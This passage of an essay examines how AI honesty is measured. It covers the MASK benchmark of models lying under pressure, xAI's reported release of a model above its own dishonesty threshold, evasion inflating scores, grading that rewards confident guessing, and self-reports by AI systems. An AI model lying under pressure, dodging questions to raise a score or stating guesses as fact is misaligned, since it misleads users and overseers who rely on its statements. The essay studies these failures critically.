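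Later scores are often much better, but sources calculate them differently. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, ranks models by how often they don't lie, with a top score of 96.3%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score for a programming model and several others. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model lied, which was more than Grok 4's 43% even though xAI had trained the new model to be honest. By the time of the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role.

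| Source | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cases without a lie | 72.3% |
| Scale Labs | Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | Cases without a lie | 95.3% |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | gpt-oss-120b | Honesty score | 88.3% |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | Code World Model | Honesty score | About 45% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Lies | 49% |
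| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Lies, leaving out obvious role-play | 1.9% |

The grading can matter for release decisions. According to a forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had set itself a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on this benchmark and then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. The company said this was because it didn't expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

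*Smarter Models Lie Less*, another forum post, objects to the leaderboard's measure because a model can improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. An assistant that dodged every question would score 100%. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of responses, so a model with a score of 96% may have stated its belief in only 61–71% of cases. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators replied that dropping the cases without a belief could make comparisons unfair, since each model would be scored on different examples, and that total evasion should count as zero lies. That is fair if the aim is to count lies, but the driver also needs to know how often she will get an answer.

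### What a mismatch proves

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise two problems with labelling individual answers as lies in this way. First, a model that follows a prompt to mislead someone may be playing a part, as the assistant did with Walt. Second, the prompt may change what the model believes, in which case its answer is sincere even though it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence, but Smith and colleagues found that prompts can sometimes appear to alter a model's beliefs.

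If the driver tells the assistant that an engineer has just closed the bridge, a neutral question in a fresh chat won't show what the assistant believes then. An evaluator should estimate the belief in the conversation where the assistant made the statement, using the assistant's route or activations. xAI's change to the grading deals with role-play but not with altered beliefs, and it requires the grader to decide when role-play is obvious. Because the model changed along with the grading, nobody can tell from the two cards how much each change contributed to the fall from 49% to 1.9%.

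A lie also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues wrote that intention into their scenarios and didn't test for it. Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical helps to distinguish the two. Similarly, a tester could tell the assistant that the driver can see the bridge from her cab. If the assistant says "closed" only when she can't check, that suggests it is responding to what she might believe, but if it says "closed" whenever she objects, it may just have learned to agree.

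Someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still use the MASK results. Ren and colleagues estimate a model's beliefs by asking it neutral questions, then compare those answers with what it says under pressure. Because both are statements, a follower of Brandom can read each lie as a conflict between commitments. A representationalist must also assume that the neutral answers express an internal state. If a model gave the same false answer with and without pressure, the benchmark would count it as honest.

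### Answers without a belief

In the example of 100 claims, a belief lay behind every statement, but real systems often guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and they compare the models to students guessing on a hard exam.

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An assistant with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so it should always guess to maximize its score. If a wrong answer instead loses $c$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above $c/(1 + c)$. A penalty of three points sets that threshold at 75%, which would suit a driver who faces a long detour if the answer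 is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues would change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, because a separate test for invented facts does little if everything else rewards guessing. This seems right about incentives, but better scoring won't remove every error. They also trace some errors to the first stage of training, where a model that can't distinguish a false statement from a true one will sometimes produce the false one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes this result as a lower bound on how often a model states falsehoods confidently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their judgements can reward an invented answer over "I don't know".

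The social-normative account describes what is wrong with a guess better than the representational account does. A speaker who states a guess as a plain claim has no entitlement to it, even though the guess isn't a lie, since the system doesn't believe the opposite. MASK would usually classify it as "no belief". In the example, the officer would challenge all 40 unsupported claims, while a benchmark that scores claims as right or wrong would award points for the 25 that were true.

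Other researchers measure this fault from behaviour alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores 14 models on 3,000 items for what it calls epistemic honesty. Scores range from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude-5-Sonnet. Models with similar overall scores can differ in when they answer and how confident they sound.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) tested models for government use in Dutch and found that a model's scores for honesty and factual accuracy could differ sharply. GPT-5 had the best score for factuality (0.76) and the worst for honesty (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models, the two scores had a weak tendency to rise together. The study focuses on confidently wrong answers, which may be lies, guesses or honest mistakes. A buyer who sees an "honesty" score should therefore check whether anyone compared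 the model's statements with its beliefs.

### Reference and commitment

Poibeau thinks debates about reference leave the question of factuality largely unresolved, and draws on Brandom to shift attention to assertion, commitment and accountability. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) contributes to these debates. It applies the idea of a chain of use to a model that writes about the mathematician Peano, and adds that speakers can refer to him without thinking about the chain, as children do. Even if its argument succeeds, a model that writes "Peano invented the telephone" has referred to Peano and still said something false.

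Poibeau is right that reference doesn't settle accuracy. It helps with the first step of the procedure, determining which bridge the assistant is talking about, but it doesn't establish the bridge's condition. Attending to the assistant's commitments helps the driver work out what else the assistant must accept and what support to ask for. It also exposes claims that change from one answer to the next.

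Being accountable for a claim doesn't make it accurate either, since six of the claims that the assistant supported well were false. Nobody could check a claim without first knowing which bridge it was about, so an account of commitment also needs some account of reference.

### What a system says about itself

Suppose the assistant says, "I believe that the bridge is open." Taken literally, this is a claim about the assistant. It is true if the assistant has that belief, even if the bridge is closed. To check the claim, the driver would have to estimate what the assistant believes, so steps 2 and 4 partly overlap. To judge whether the assistant was honest, she would also need to know what it believes about its own beliefs, and there is no established way to measure that. If a researcher chose her probe because it agreed with a model's self-reports, using it to check those reports would be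 circular, as it was for accuracy.

After GPT-4o answered a pressure prompt, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had told the truth, using wording meant to remove the pressure. Apart from evasive answers, these self-reports agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. This gives the labels some support. It is weaker evidence that the model can observe its own states, because anyone who knows the facts can recognize a false press statement by reading it.

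Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, distinguishes four kinds of statement that AI systems make about themselves. Some kinds can be checked much more fully than others.

| Kind of statement | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| About how the system works | "I have no live traffic data" | The developer's record of its tools and inputs |
| About preferences or policies | "I would rather not guess" | Whether it declines to guess when it is free to |
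| About feelings, whether good or bad | "I find this route interesting" | None that people agree on |
| About conscious experience | "There is something it is like to plan this route" | None that people agree on |

Statements of uncertainty belong in the first row. If the assistant says it is 70% sure, people can check how often it is right when it says so, and whether its decisions fit that figure.

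For the last two kinds, Petruzella describes a credibility trap. If developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, its denials may only reflect the training. The same problem arises if they train it to claim consciousness, to express uncertainty, or in any other way that shapes these answers. Training also shapes what an assistant says about bridges, but people can check those statements by looking at the bridges.

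Petruzella's main complaint is that people treat chatbots inconsistently. On most subjects, they treat a chatbot as an informant rather than an instrument. They argue with it, accept its corrections and expect it to be consistent. Yet when it talks about its feelings, the same people often dismiss whatever it says. Petruzella asks only that people assess these reports by the procedures we apply to other testimony, not that they believe them. On this view, people engaged in a practice of giving and asking for reasons can't legitimately refuse to consider a whole class of claims.

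Some of the difference has a principled basis, which Petruzella grants in part. A good record on bridges is no evidence of reliability about feelings, just as a witness with excellent eyesight may be a poor judge of her own motives. That justifies giving these reports much less weight, but it doesn't justify calling them false. An officer who called "I find this route interesting" true would be asserting that the assistant finds it interesting, and he has no grounds for asserting or denying that. A representationalist has the same difficulty, because nobody has established which internal state would make the report true. Both can only record what the assistant said and how its developers trained it to talk about itself, and mark the claim as unchecked.
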